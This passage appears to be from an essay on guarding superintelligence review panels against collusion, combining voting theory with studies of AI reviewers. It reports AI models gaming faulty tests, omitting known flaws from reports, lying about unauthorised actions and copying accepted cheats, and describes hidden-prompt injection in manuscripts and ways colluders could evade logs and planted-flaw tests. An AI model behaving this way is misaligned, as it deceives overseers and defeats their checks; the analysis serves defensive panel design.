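Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on 2026 models, but several related studies suggest that some of them behave much better. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test, published in January 2026, that gave 13 models requests ranging from innocent curiosity to academic fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when the user asked once. When the user followed up with simple replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with some of the requests. The Claude models resisted longest. A panel member with months of access to an AI reviewer would have time for many such follow-ups.

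Rule-breaking has also fallen sharply in several families of models. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) tested 44 model versions on the same 20 small programming tasks under three levels of pressure. In every task, one of the five automatic tests contradicted the written specification, so any solution that followed the specification would fail that test. The models cheated in 64% of attempts, nearly always by writing code that produced the faulty test's expected answer.

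| Model | Released | Attempts in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | September–October 2026 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 90% |

The model version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and the pressure together explained 5%. Other versions in the same family predicted a version's behaviour poorly. A panel therefore needs to test the exact version it will use, and test again after every update.

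This is only indirect evidence about collusion, because nobody asked the models to cheat. Some may have treated passing the tests as the user's goal. In an earlier study with the same tasks, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) added a sentence telling the models that the specification took priority over the tests. None of the seven models then cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Telling the models that a human auditor would review every file change had no reliable effect.

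Two other results from that study are more worrying for a panel. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked what it would do in a described dilemma, but it cheated in 86% of the coding attempts. An AI reviewer's assurance that it would never hide a flaw is therefore weak evidence. In their reasoning, GPT-5.6 and the Qwen and DeepSeek models recognised the contradiction 95% of the time, but they clearly disclosed it to the user only 27% of the time. An AI reviewer that behaved this way would leave flaws it had identified out of its report, although someone who read its reasoning could find them there.

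### Instructions hidden in submitted papers

Some authors have already tried to influence AI reviewers by putting instructions in their manuscripts where human readers would not see them. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, discusses 18 such manuscripts. Some of the instructions only called for a positive review, and others listed strengths the review should praise. The newspaper Nikkei traced papers like these to 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review*. One author planned to withdraw the paper, while another defended the instruction as a way to test whether reviewers were following the rules.

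The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned in 2025, after it had chosen its papers, that some submissions contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls this scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden its reviewers to use AI, and compares it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. Under the much stricter 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject everything submitted by an author who hides such an instruction, whether or not all the co-authors knew about it.

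ICML's 2026 programme chairs also used hidden instructions. They explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) that they put one in every submission to make AI-written reviews recognisable. They detected AI use in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use it, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of those reviewers. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

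That figure is for a harmless request to include certain phrases, and a model that follows it might still refuse to conceal a serious flaw. However, *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) mentions experiments in which hidden instructions raised papers' scores and made AI reviewers more likely to recommend acceptance. The article is about a biomechanics paper that Taylor & Francis retracted after its authors confirmed they had inserted such instructions. Human editors had not stopped its publication.

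NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set the same kind of trap for its reviewers in 2026, and some of them objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he sometimes converts papers to another file format, which makes some hidden instructions visible. He noticed the hidden text in one paper this way and at first rejected the paper because he assumed its authors had planted it.

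Conferences can deter most authors by threatening to reject their papers, but that threat would do little to deter someone who expected to gain control of a superintelligence. A panel would do better to have someone other than the author convert the whole submission to plain text and give every member the same copy. This is harder for a large design than for a short paper, because an AI reviewer might also read program code and thousands of experimental records, any of which could contain text that no human member reads.

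### Loyalty from training or configuration

The people who prepare an AI reviewer choose its model, practice examples and standing instructions, so they can make it lenient without asking it to lie. In the die-roll experiments, half of the people who chose training data chose some degree of cheating, compared with about 5% when people reported for themselves. Köbis and colleagues attribute such differences to deniability, since people can get the dishonest result without stating it. An enhanced reviewer who would never ask for a false verdict might still train an AI colleague on reviews that treat a certain kind of risk as unimportant.

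Merely choosing between ready-made AI systems can have the same effect. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If enhanced reviewers could see the records of several AI reviewers and choose between them, they could pick the one that had been most lenient with similar designs.

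Loyalty could also develop unintentionally, because training can make a model favour whoever grades it. This is deference if the graders believe their verdicts, but collusion if they knowingly reward the AI reviewer for overlooking a flaw.

An instilled loyalty is probably the hardest of the four routes to detect. A message to the AI reviewer or a hidden passage in the design leaves text that someone can find, but a loyalty from training may show only when the reviewer assesses the kind of work it favours.

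### How cheating spreads among AI agents

An AI reviewer might also join in wrongdoing because others have got away with it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. Their instructions forbade them to get around the faulty test, and they could obey by failing it or reporting it.

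Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see a record of their colleagues' work and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a colleague's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat may have seemed like permission, or may have shown the agents how to cheat. The second explanation matters less for a panel, because voting to pass a flawed design takes no skill. Permission had a large effect by itself. When agents worked alone and saw no cheat, but read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in a team with an empty record, who did not see that sentence, cheated in 4 of 68.

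Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats copied them. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest colleague worked better, but 82% of warned agents still cheated if the cheat had already been accepted, compared with 20% if it had not.

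An AI reviewer on a panel should not read the minutes of earlier meetings in which members passed work despite known flaws. Starting a fresh copy of the reviewer for each verdict would help. Agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

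The results are less alarming for reviewers than for workers. The AI reviewer that rejected 171 of the 172 cheats was the same model as the agents that copied them, so a model that cheats readily to finish a task can still be strict about other agents' cheating, although nobody asked that reviewer to be lenient. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

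### An interest of the AI reviewer's own

An AI reviewer might have an incentive to approve a flawed design, for instance because the finished system would run on a later version of the same model. The enhanced reviewers might want it approved because they expect to control the system. The two sides could collude without contacting each other, just as AI sellers in simulated markets can keep prices high without exchanging messages.

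There is little direct evidence of collusion between enhanced humans and AI reviewers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. That suggests the two AI reviewers would be more likely to cooperate with each other, or with an AI system that helped write the design, than with enhanced humans. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents shared ways to cheat on a task through a message board. The foundation knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It thinks the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, which would make them a poor sample of AI systems in general.

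### Why AI reviewers might be easy partners

AI reviewers can be easy to recruit into collusion because developers design them to follow instructions. In *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), seven of twelve models followed the user's instructions in both tests, regardless of the payoff. This made them easy to exploit but also easy to stop, so whether such a reviewer acts honestly depends on the person instructing it.

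Colluders with access to the same model could also test in private how it responds to a request before they risk making one on the panel. They can't do this with an unenhanced colleague.

If both AI reviewers on the example panel run the same model, a method that wins over one will probably win over the other, and the enhanced reviewers would have five votes. Using two different models can help or hurt, depending on how many AI votes the colluders need. Suppose they have a 30% chance of winning over any given model, independently of the others. They need only one extra vote, so using two different models raises their chance of success from 30% to 51%. If they needed both AI votes, using different models would cut it from 30% to 9%.

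### Why they might be poor ones

A panel can supervise an AI reviewer much more closely than it can supervise a person. It can log the AI reviewer's messages, so colluders would leave a record of any request. It can also start a fresh copy of the AI for each verdict, so colluders could not easily promise a later reward.

The panel can also test an AI reviewer on designs with planted flaws. Suppose an honest reviewer reports 80% of planted flaws, and one that is loyal to a certain author reports 20% of those in that author's work. If the panel submits ten designs with one planted flaw each under the author's name, the loyal reviewer will report five or fewer flaws 99% of the time, and the honest one will do so 3% of the time. The test fails if the loyalty covers only a type of flaw that nobody thought to plant, or if the AI reviewer recognises that it is being tested. The test would be much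 harder to run on an enhanced human, who would remember earlier tests and might hear about them from colleagues.

Researchers can look for dishonesty inside a model. *The Agent Knew* (2026) studied four open-weight models. After reading the fact that should have stopped them, the models still took an unauthorised action in 2 to 13% of cases. The two that did so least often were the most likely to lie about it, with false reports after 46% and 71% of their violations. Researchers could forecast both the violations and the lies from the models' internal states. This method requires access to a model's weights (its parameters), which a panel that rents the model from a company may not have.

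All these safeguards depend on the supervisor being honest. The access used to read the logs and test the reviewer also lets a dishonest supervisor edit the logs and train the reviewer to pass the tests.

### Who should control the AI seats

Controlling an AI seat includes choosing the exact model version, writing its standing instructions, preparing the copy of the design it reads, running the tests and keeping the logs. If the enhanced reviewers on the example panel did all this, they could control five of the seven votes, and the AI members would make the panel look more independent than it was.

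Giving control to the two unenhanced reviewers would create a similar problem. They could also want a share of the power from a superintelligence, and with the two AI votes they would have four, enough to pass a design over the objections of every enhanced member.

An AI company would know its model best, but might have a strong interest in the outcome, especially if it hoped to build the system. It could also influence both AI seats if it supplied the model for each.

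The best choice is therefore an outside body with no vote and no stake in the design. The AAAI-26 conference offers a modest precedent: its organisers added a clearly labelled AI review to each paper instead of leaving authors or reviewers to supply one. The outside body should hold the models' weights so it can inspect them and start fresh copies itself. All human members, enhanced or not, should be able to read the instructions and logs but not change them.

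The outside body would still need help from enhanced people, because it could not write realistic test cases for work beyond its level. Enhanced people could contribute tests and training examples for AI systems and unenhanced experts to check, but the checkers might all miss a subtle bias. To reduce this risk, the body could use a model trained before any enhanced researcher existed, which would be possible if AI development had halted first. The enhanced group could not have influenced that model's training, but if the weights were public, they might have had decades to study its weaknesses. The body could keep the weights secret, but fewer independent researchers could then look for weaknesses and report them.

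## How votes, objections and audits should be arranged

An outside body can keep the enhanced reviewers from controlling the AI reviewers, but the panel also needs a rule for turning seven opinions into a verdict. The enhanced reviewers can see more of the design than anyone else, so giving them most of the voting power makes the best use of the panel when reviewers are honest, but it also lets them approve whatever they like if they collude.

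### The best weights for honest reviewers

Equal votes waste information when some members judge much better than others. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how to weight the votes instead. If members err independently and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, a member who is right with probability p should have the weight

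w = ln(p / (1 − p))

By Bayes' rule, an independent vote from someone who is right with probability p multiplies the odds on the verdict they support by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so each vote gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for someone who tosses a coin. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best members alone. Suitable weights raise this to 92.7%, because the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

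Suppose that on the example panel each enhanced reviewer is right 95% of the time, each AI reviewer 80% and each unenhanced reviewer 60%. Their weights are 2.94, 1.39 and 0.41. The three enhanced reviewers have a combined weight of 8.83 and the other four have 3.58, so the enhanced reviewers are a decisive group, meaning their votes are enough to pass the work however the others vote. The other four change the result only if the enhanced reviewers split two to one and all four side with the one in the minority.

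If members are honest and independent, the weighted panel is right 99.4% of the time, compared with 98.2% for equal votes. But the enhanced reviewers would reach 99.3% by majority vote among themselves, so the other four members add only about 0.1 percentage points.

Correlated errors change the weights a great deal. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating members whose errors are correlated as one bloc, with a single weight based on how often the bloc is right. If the three enhanced reviewers always erred together, they would share a weight of 2.94, and the other four could overrule them. The right weights therefore depend on a correlation that nobody can measure until enhanced people exist.

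The voting rule should also depend on how bad each mistake would be. If the odds that a design is sound are even before the vote, they rise to about 190 to 1 when the enhanced reviewers vote to pass it and everyone else votes to reject it. The panel should then pass the design unless a wrong pass is more than 190 times as bad as a wrong rejection, which it surely is for a superintelligence. If a wrong pass were 1,000 times as bad, the enhanced reviewers would also need an AI reviewer's vote, even on a panel where everyone was honest.

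The formula fails if members want different things. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), an early derivation of such rules, assumes that members have "identical objectives" and differ only in ability. The formula would therefore weight a colluder's vote by how well they can judge, even though the vote doesn't reflect that ability.

Weights based on past performance protect against members who have always been unreliable. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, Stan and Napoletano (2026) put three small AI models on a panel and estimated each one's reliability from about 25 questions with known answers. When two of the three argued persistently for wrong answers, a simple majority was right on only 37% of true-or-false questions. Reliability weights raised this to 73%, because those two models got negative weights and their support for an answer counted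 against it. However, a member who is honest during calibration and turns hostile later keeps the same weight until someone estimates the weights again. An enhanced reviewer who was honest for years and lied only about the design that mattered would still have a weight of 2.94 when voting on it.

### One hidden flaw under three rules

Under an objection rule, one member's objection stops the work from passing. To compare this rule with voting, assume that the design has one hidden flaw and that each enhanced reviewer has an 80% chance of finding it, each AI reviewer 40% and each unenhanced reviewer 15%, all independently. If everyone is honest, the chance that all seven miss the flaw is 0.2³ × 0.6² × 0.85², or about 0.2%.

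The table gives the chance that the panel blocks the flawed design. The last row shows how often the panel would block a sound design if each member mistakenly objected 5% of the time.

| | One objection blocks | Two objections block | Four votes block (majority rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven members are honest | 99.8% | 97% | 50% |
| The enhanced reviewers stay silent | 74% | 30% | 0.4% |
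| They stay silent, and the two AI reviewers share every blind spot | 57% | 41% | 0.9% |
| They stay silent, and the AI reviewers defer to them or join them | 28% | 2% | 0% |
| A sound design, wrongly blocked | 30% | 4% | 0.02% |

Majority rule does badly even with honest members, because four people have to find the same flaw. Discussion would help, since a member who found it could show the others. But if the enhanced reviewers were colluding, that member would have to convince all three of the other honest members to get four votes.

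The objection rule needs only one person to find the flaw, so it still works fairly well when the ablest members are silent. It also makes a single honest enhanced reviewer very valuable. The catch rate is 74% if all three enhanced reviewers stay silent and 95% if only two do.

Requiring two objections looks like a good compromise when all the reviewers are honest, but its catch rate falls to 30% when the enhanced reviewers collude. The rule also counts two AI reviewers with identical blind spots as separate objectors, which is why the figure in the third row is higher than in the second.

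The results are sensitive to how likely each unenhanced reviewer is to find the flaw. If that chance were 5% instead of 15%, the 74% would fall to 68% and the 28% to 10%. Colluders who could choose the flaw would pick one the others were likely to miss.

Blocking 30% of sound designs is a serious drawback, and members may object mistakenly more often than the estimated 5%. A member with a veto could also hold up a sound design to win concessions for their own institution or to help a rival project.

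### Why a doubtful member may keep quiet

An objection rule can also discourage objections. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied juries that must be unanimous to convict, much as a panel under an objection rule can pass a design only if nobody objects. A juror's vote to acquit changes the result only when everyone else has voted to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the other eleven probably saw good evidence of guilt, and vote to convict despite having doubts.

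On the example panel, an unenhanced reviewer can make a difference only when the other six all vote to pass. With the accuracies used for the weights, six such votes put the odds that the design is sound at about 165,000 to 1, and the reviewer's own doubt lowers them only to 110,000 to 1. This reviewer would keep quiet even without seeing anyone's vote or deferring to anyone's title. If several members reason this way, the panel loses the independent checks that the objection rule was meant to use. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that a unanimity rule can produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may convict more innocent people. Chen (2002) reports in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen also thinks unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had believed.

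The calculation applies to vague doubts. But a reviewer who has found a contradiction between pages 12 and 80 can show it to the others, and six votes to pass do not resolve it. A panel should therefore ask members to report specific flaws and questions, without asking weaker members for an overall verdict, since they have good reason to distrust their own.

### When everybody agrees

A unanimous pass may mean that somebody has captured the panel. In the Talmud's account, the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, acquitted a defendant of a capital crime if every judge voted to convict. Torun Dewan, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, argues in *When Consensus Acquits* that this rule was a sensible defence against a ruler who could force a whole bench to convict.

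Suppose seven equally able members are each right 80% of the time. If they are certainly free, a 6–1 vote to pass multiplies the odds that the design is sound by 4⁵, or 1,024, and a 7–0 vote multiplies them by 4⁷, or 16,384. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone controls the whole panel and makes it pass anything. The 7–0 vote then multiplies the odds by

(0.99 × 0.8⁷ + 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.2⁷ + 0.01)

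which is only about 22. The 6–1 vote still counts for 1,024, because in this model a captured panel never produces a dissenter. With seven such members, the 6–1 vote is the stronger evidence whenever the chance of capture is above roughly one in 5,000.

Colluders who controlled every seat could tell one member to dissent for show, although Dewan argues that non-unanimous verdicts are harder for a captor to obtain. Dewan also says the rule does not help where capture works through a standing majority, as in a packed constitutional court. Four colluders on the example panel could pass a design 4–3 without a suspicious unanimous vote.

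Acquitting on unanimity seems to conflict with an objection rule, which passes a design only when nobody still objects. The panel can avoid the conflict by looking at how it reached agreement. A design has had some real checking if its author answered a dozen serious objections. If a long, difficult design drew no objections, the panel should call in new reviewers before passing it.

### Objections that require an answer

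Under a middle rule, the author must answer an objection in a way the objector can check, but the objection does not settle the matter by itself. If an unenhanced reviewer asked what happens when thousands of copies of the system exchange messages, the author could not reply that the theory covers this case. The author might instead predict the result of an experiment with many small copies and then run it, or write out the disputed step for a proof checker.

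Some evidence suggests that this makes reviewing easier. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) split the checking of mathematical proofs between two AI models. The first searched for possible errors, looking at the whole proof and then at smaller and smaller parts. The second decided whether each suggested error was real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejected a proof only if the second model confirmed an error.

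On research-level problems, the same AI model was much better at judging a named error than a whole proof. Given one valid and one invalid case, it would rank them correctly 68% of the time for whole proofs and 90% of the time for named errors. When the threshold was set to reject at most 5% of valid proofs, repeated votes on whole proofs rejected 36% of the invalid ones, while the two-stage system rejected 58%. The two-stage system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it.

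Nie and colleagues chose weak models so that the models could not reliably solve the problems, which makes the result more relevant to unenhanced reviewers. But they wanted above all to avoid discarding a rare correct proof, so an unconfirmed objection had no effect. A panel judging a superintelligence should put avoiding the acceptance of a flawed design first, so an objection that nobody can settle should hold the design back.

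Suppose honest authors can answer 80% of mistaken objections. Each member then wrongly blocks a sound design 1% of the time instead of 5%, and the panel blocks 7% of sound designs instead of 30%. But a flawed design's author will sometimes talk an objector out of a valid objection. If this happens 10% of the time, the catch rate with silent enhanced reviewers drops only from 74% to 69%. If it happens half the time, the rate drops to 45%. An enhanced author trying to deceive an unenhanced objector might well succeed at least half the time, so nearly all the rule's value depends on what counts as an answer.

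### Who decides whether the answer is good enough

If the objector decides whether an objection stands, a stubborn member still has a veto. If the panel decides by majority, three colluders need only one more vote to dismiss every objection, and with weighted voting they wouldn't need the extra vote.

*Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) illustrates both problems with a simulation in which several parties share one AI model and vote on corrections to it. Under a two-of-three majority, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. Under unanimity, when some of the data were wrong, a mistaken party vetoed the correct change in 32 of 200 cases. The conflicts disappeared when a veto stood only if an outside test house remeasured the disputed cases and agreed. But the simulated test house was always right, so this arrangement was bound to work.

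A real adjudicator would not know whether a safety theory is true, so they should decide only whether the author supplied a test, calculation or proof that someone at the objector's level could check, and whether it came out as the author said it would. An outsider can often decide this without understanding the theory, and the adjudicator need not say whether the design is safe. The objector should choose any test data, or have the adjudicator choose them, because the author could pick only cases that give the predicted result.

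Under this rule, some sound designs would never pass. In the dispute over the abc conjecture, outsiders asked for years about one step that insiders called simple. In a similar dispute, the panel would have to wait until somebody wrote the step out in checkable form, even if the insiders were right. That delay is tolerable if AI development has stopped, but enforcing it would be much harder if a competitor were about to build a superintelligence without any panel.

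### A well-informed auditor who can be bought

Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms, where the person best placed to judge someone's work is often too close to that person. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor inspects some of the worker's output and tells the owner how many pieces are faulty. If the supervisor and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can pay the supervisor a fixed salary, so the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and can penalise the worker for the reported faults.

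Private deals between the worker and the supervisor undermine this arrangement. The worker will offer something to avoid the penalty, and a supervisor on a fixed salary gains by accepting it. In Tirole's example, the owner has no other way to observe the quality of the work, so a supervisor who can make such deals is useless. If the owner could see later how well the product worked, the owner could reward the supervisor for accurate reports, but with a superintelligence the result might come too late.

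The favours are usually non-monetary, because payments would leave evidence. Tirole mentions defence contractors who hire the officials they used to deal with, and foremen who protect their workers and get a quieter workshop in return. An enhanced author could offer an enhanced reviewer shared credit, a job or friendship. Because the author knows about the flaw, they can see whether the reviewer kept a promise to hide it, while the public cannot tell whether the reviewer was loyal to them. Tirole argues that this gives the supervisor and the worker an advantage over the owner in enforcing an unspoken bargain.

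One remedy is to bring in an outsider. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who are expensive but honest. The best contract may use the internal auditor routinely and send in an external one at random. On the example panel, the enhanced reviewers resemble the internal auditor. The unenhanced reviewers resemble the external auditor but see less.

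A poorly informed auditor can still deter collusion if the penalty is large enough. Let G be what the colluders gain if the flawed design passes, L what they lose if an honest reviewer exposes them, and q the chance of that. Collusion does not pay if

L > G(1 − q)/q

In the earlier example, q is 0.74 with honest AI and unenhanced reviewers, so the penalty has to be only 0.35 times the gain. With the unenhanced reviewers alone, q is 0.28 and the penalty must be 2.6 times the gain, or 6.2 times if they check a randomly chosen half of the designs. Random audits save effort when there are many routine designs, but a panel should check every design for a superintelligence.

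Penalties can also backfire. Kofman and Lawarree find that punishing the manager more heavily raises the bribe the manager will offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. A panel should therefore be lenient with an author whose reviewer reports an honest mistake, and reserve severe penalties for concealment. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) add that even very stiff sanctions on fraud do not make an auditor worth hiring if the auditor is easy enough to compromise.

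Penalties may not deter collusion over the design the panel fears most, one that would give the colluders control of a superintelligence, because nobody could punish them afterwards. Deterrence therefore depends entirely on exposing them before the design is built. An inexpert reviewer's 28% chance of exposing them might discourage people who wanted money or prestige, but probably not people who expected to rule the world.

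Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) shows that, in a simple model where a supervisor reports on an employee to the owner, the possibility of collusion does not raise the owner's costs if the report is hard information, meaning evidence that others can verify. The model is about how hard an employee works, not about a flaw that only a few people can see, but it supports asking reviewers for test results and proofs instead of expert opinions.

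Outsiders also need their own evidence. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors of AI systems on who appointed them, which model they use and where their data come from. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores zero if it runs the audited company's model on logs the company supplied. An unenhanced reviewer who relied on an enhanced colleague to explain the author's own data would similarly lack independence.

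### Sealed first verdicts and hidden identities

Under a sealed procedure, each member writes down their findings before learning what anyone else thinks, so members cannot defer to one another at this stage. An outside body keeps the originals, which leaves a record of anyone who reported a flaw and later withdrew the report.

Stan and Napoletano's experiment shows that discussion can make a panel with hostile members much less accurate. When two of the three models were hostile, weighting the opening answers by each model's reliability gave the right result 93% of the time. After two rounds of discussion, accuracy fell to 74% because the hostile models had persuaded the honest one to abandon correct answers. The models were much weaker than current ones, and the hostile ones revealed themselves during calibration, which real colluders would not do.

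The panel has to seal reports by restricting access to them, not just by instructing members to judge independently, because Wei and colleagues found that prompts discouraging conformity did not restore independence among AI reviewers. Members should still talk after submitting their reports so that a reviewer who has found a flaw can explain it, but the panel should treat every flaw in the sealed reports as an open objection until the author has answered it. The Sanhedrin had its most junior judges vote first, which was a partial form of sealing.

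Sealed verdicts do not stop members from colluding if they agreed on a lie before the panel met or can predict each other's verdicts. Hiding members' names makes such collusion harder. Tirole points out that anonymous refereeing makes the relationship between author and referee a single encounter, leaving little room to exchange favours. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) shows that a supervisor's unverifiable reports are still useful if the supervisor and the person supervised collude without full knowledge of each other. This fits Drexler's view that colluders need common knowledge.

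Enhanced members might not stay anonymous for long, because there are few enhanced people in the world. The author could probably guess who was on the panel, and a reviewer's phrasing could identify them. Anonymity is more likely to protect the unenhanced members, who come from a much larger group. They would also be less swayed by authority if they did not know which comments came from enhanced colleagues. The outside body should know all the names so that it can check for conflicts of interest and hold members to account.

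### Random assignment

Colluders gain most if they can choose who reviews their work. If panel members are drawn by lot, colluders cannot be sure of having an ally on the panel. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a random panel has a corrupt majority, assuming each member is independently corrupt with the same probability. For a seven-member panel, the chance is 0.3% if 10% of the pool is corrupt and 13% if 30% is.

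The example panel reserves seats for each kind of member, so the three enhanced reviewers would be drawn from a separate, smaller pool. If four people in that pool are colluding, the chance that they fill all three seats in a random draw is 1.8% with a pool of 12 and 20% with a pool of six. The first generation of enhanced researchers might be so small, or so closely connected, that a random draw would do little to prevent collusion.

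Many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, which can help them get around random assignment. In simulations with AI agents, *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) found that a larger pool of reviewers dilutes collusion only if allies rarely review each other's papers. The larger pool no longer helped once allies could bid for those papers. Adding reviewers to each paper did not help either when some reviewers were sabotaging their competitors.

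*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models strangers who agree to bid for and praise each other's work. In a simulated population of 20,000, collusion broke down once the chance of detection reached about 8%. It spread when reviews took less effort to produce. About 68% of the population could sustain collusion when they wrote reviews by hand, compared with 92% when a machine helped. These simulated people wanted papers accepted, so the 8% figure is little evidence about anyone with more at stake. But a panel can easily apply the practical lesson, which is to prevent authors and reviewers from influencing who reviews what.

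### Planted errors

The outside body can also test members by planting known flaws. A reviewer who keeps missing flaws that their equals find is careless or dishonest. The results also help estimate how many real flaws remain. If the panel finds eight of ten planted flaws and four real ones, there were probably about five real flaws, so about one remains. This estimate will be too low if the real flaws are harder to find than the planted ones.

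Good errors are difficult to plant. The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that AI models found them all, and making harder ones required deleting text from the papers, such as a sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. This is encouraging for unenhanced organisers, who could not invent a subtle mistake in an enhanced author's theory but could remove a control experiment or an assumption from a sound design and see who noticed.

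Anyone who tests a panel by removing a piece of the work would still have to know that the piece mattered. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers checked each planted flaw. They saw the original and altered versions of an experiment side by side, chose the sounder one, and then judged whether the flaw was fair and consequential. Unenhanced people could not make these judgments reliably for the hardest work, and if enhanced people made them, the group being tested would know some of the test's secrets.

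A panel can probably plant several errors in one design without distorting the results much. Zubeldia and colleagues planted four in each altered paper and found no significant evidence that a more blatant error drew attention away from the others. Because every altered paper contained four errors, they could not tell whether the presence of other errors had any effect.

Collusion between a reviewer and the author is a more serious problem, because the author knows the original design and can tell the reviewer which flaws someone has added. The reviewer would then report every planted flaw, conceal the real one and finish the test with an excellent record. To prevent this, the outside body should use decoys, which are complete designs that look like ordinary submissions but come from authors who are dead, isolated or otherwise unable to contact the reviewers. Convincing decoys would take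 a great deal of work to produce. The body must also keep a secure list of every error it plants in a live design, and remove them all before anyone builds the system.

### Rewards for valid objections

A reward for valid objections could give colluding reviewers the reason to betray one another that they otherwise lack.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested rewards for AI agents that reported collusion. The agents stayed silent if their reports were not anonymous, because they expected retaliation. They also had to put down a deposit, so that a malicious agent could not accuse honest ones at no cost. In theory, larger coalitions were less stable because each added member was another potential informer.

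The size of the deposit relative to the reward determines how sure a reviewer must be before objecting. If a valid objection earns r and a failed one loses the deposit f, objecting is profitable on average when the chance of being right is above f/(r + f). With a reward nine times the deposit, a reviewer should object whenever that chance is above 10%. The threshold should be low when the panel is reviewing a superintelligence, because missing a flaw is much worse than losing a week to a failed objection.

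Someone still has to decide which objections are valid, and the other reviewers are poor judges if they may be colluding. *PROVE* (2026) instead trains AI reviewers by rewarding them for obtaining evidence from the agent under review, and the software environment confirms that the evidence arrived. A panel could likewise pay members for getting the author to release a missing data set or run a new test, whatever the outcome.

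Rewards can also produce fraud. An author might leave a harmless flaw for a friend to find and then split the payment with them, so the author should lose at least as much from a confirmed flaw as the objector gains. No affordable payment would be worth as much as a share in the control of a superintelligence, so rewards are more likely to work on reviewers who would have kept quiet only because they were reluctant to cause trouble.

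### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to AI systems. They score each answer by how well it helps a separate model, called the expert, predict another system's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the systems it helps to score.

Suppose the panel wants to score AI reviewer A's report on step 40 of the argument.

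1. Before reading any reports, the expert estimates the chance that another reviewer, B, will call the step faulty. Say it is 50%.
2. The expert reads A's report, which describes a fault, and raises the estimate to 80%.
3. The organisers look at what B wrote. If B also called the step faulty, A scores ln(0.80/0.50), or 0.47. If B called it sound, A scores ln(0.20/0.50), or −0.92.
4. They repeat this with every pair of reviewers and many different steps, and average the scores.

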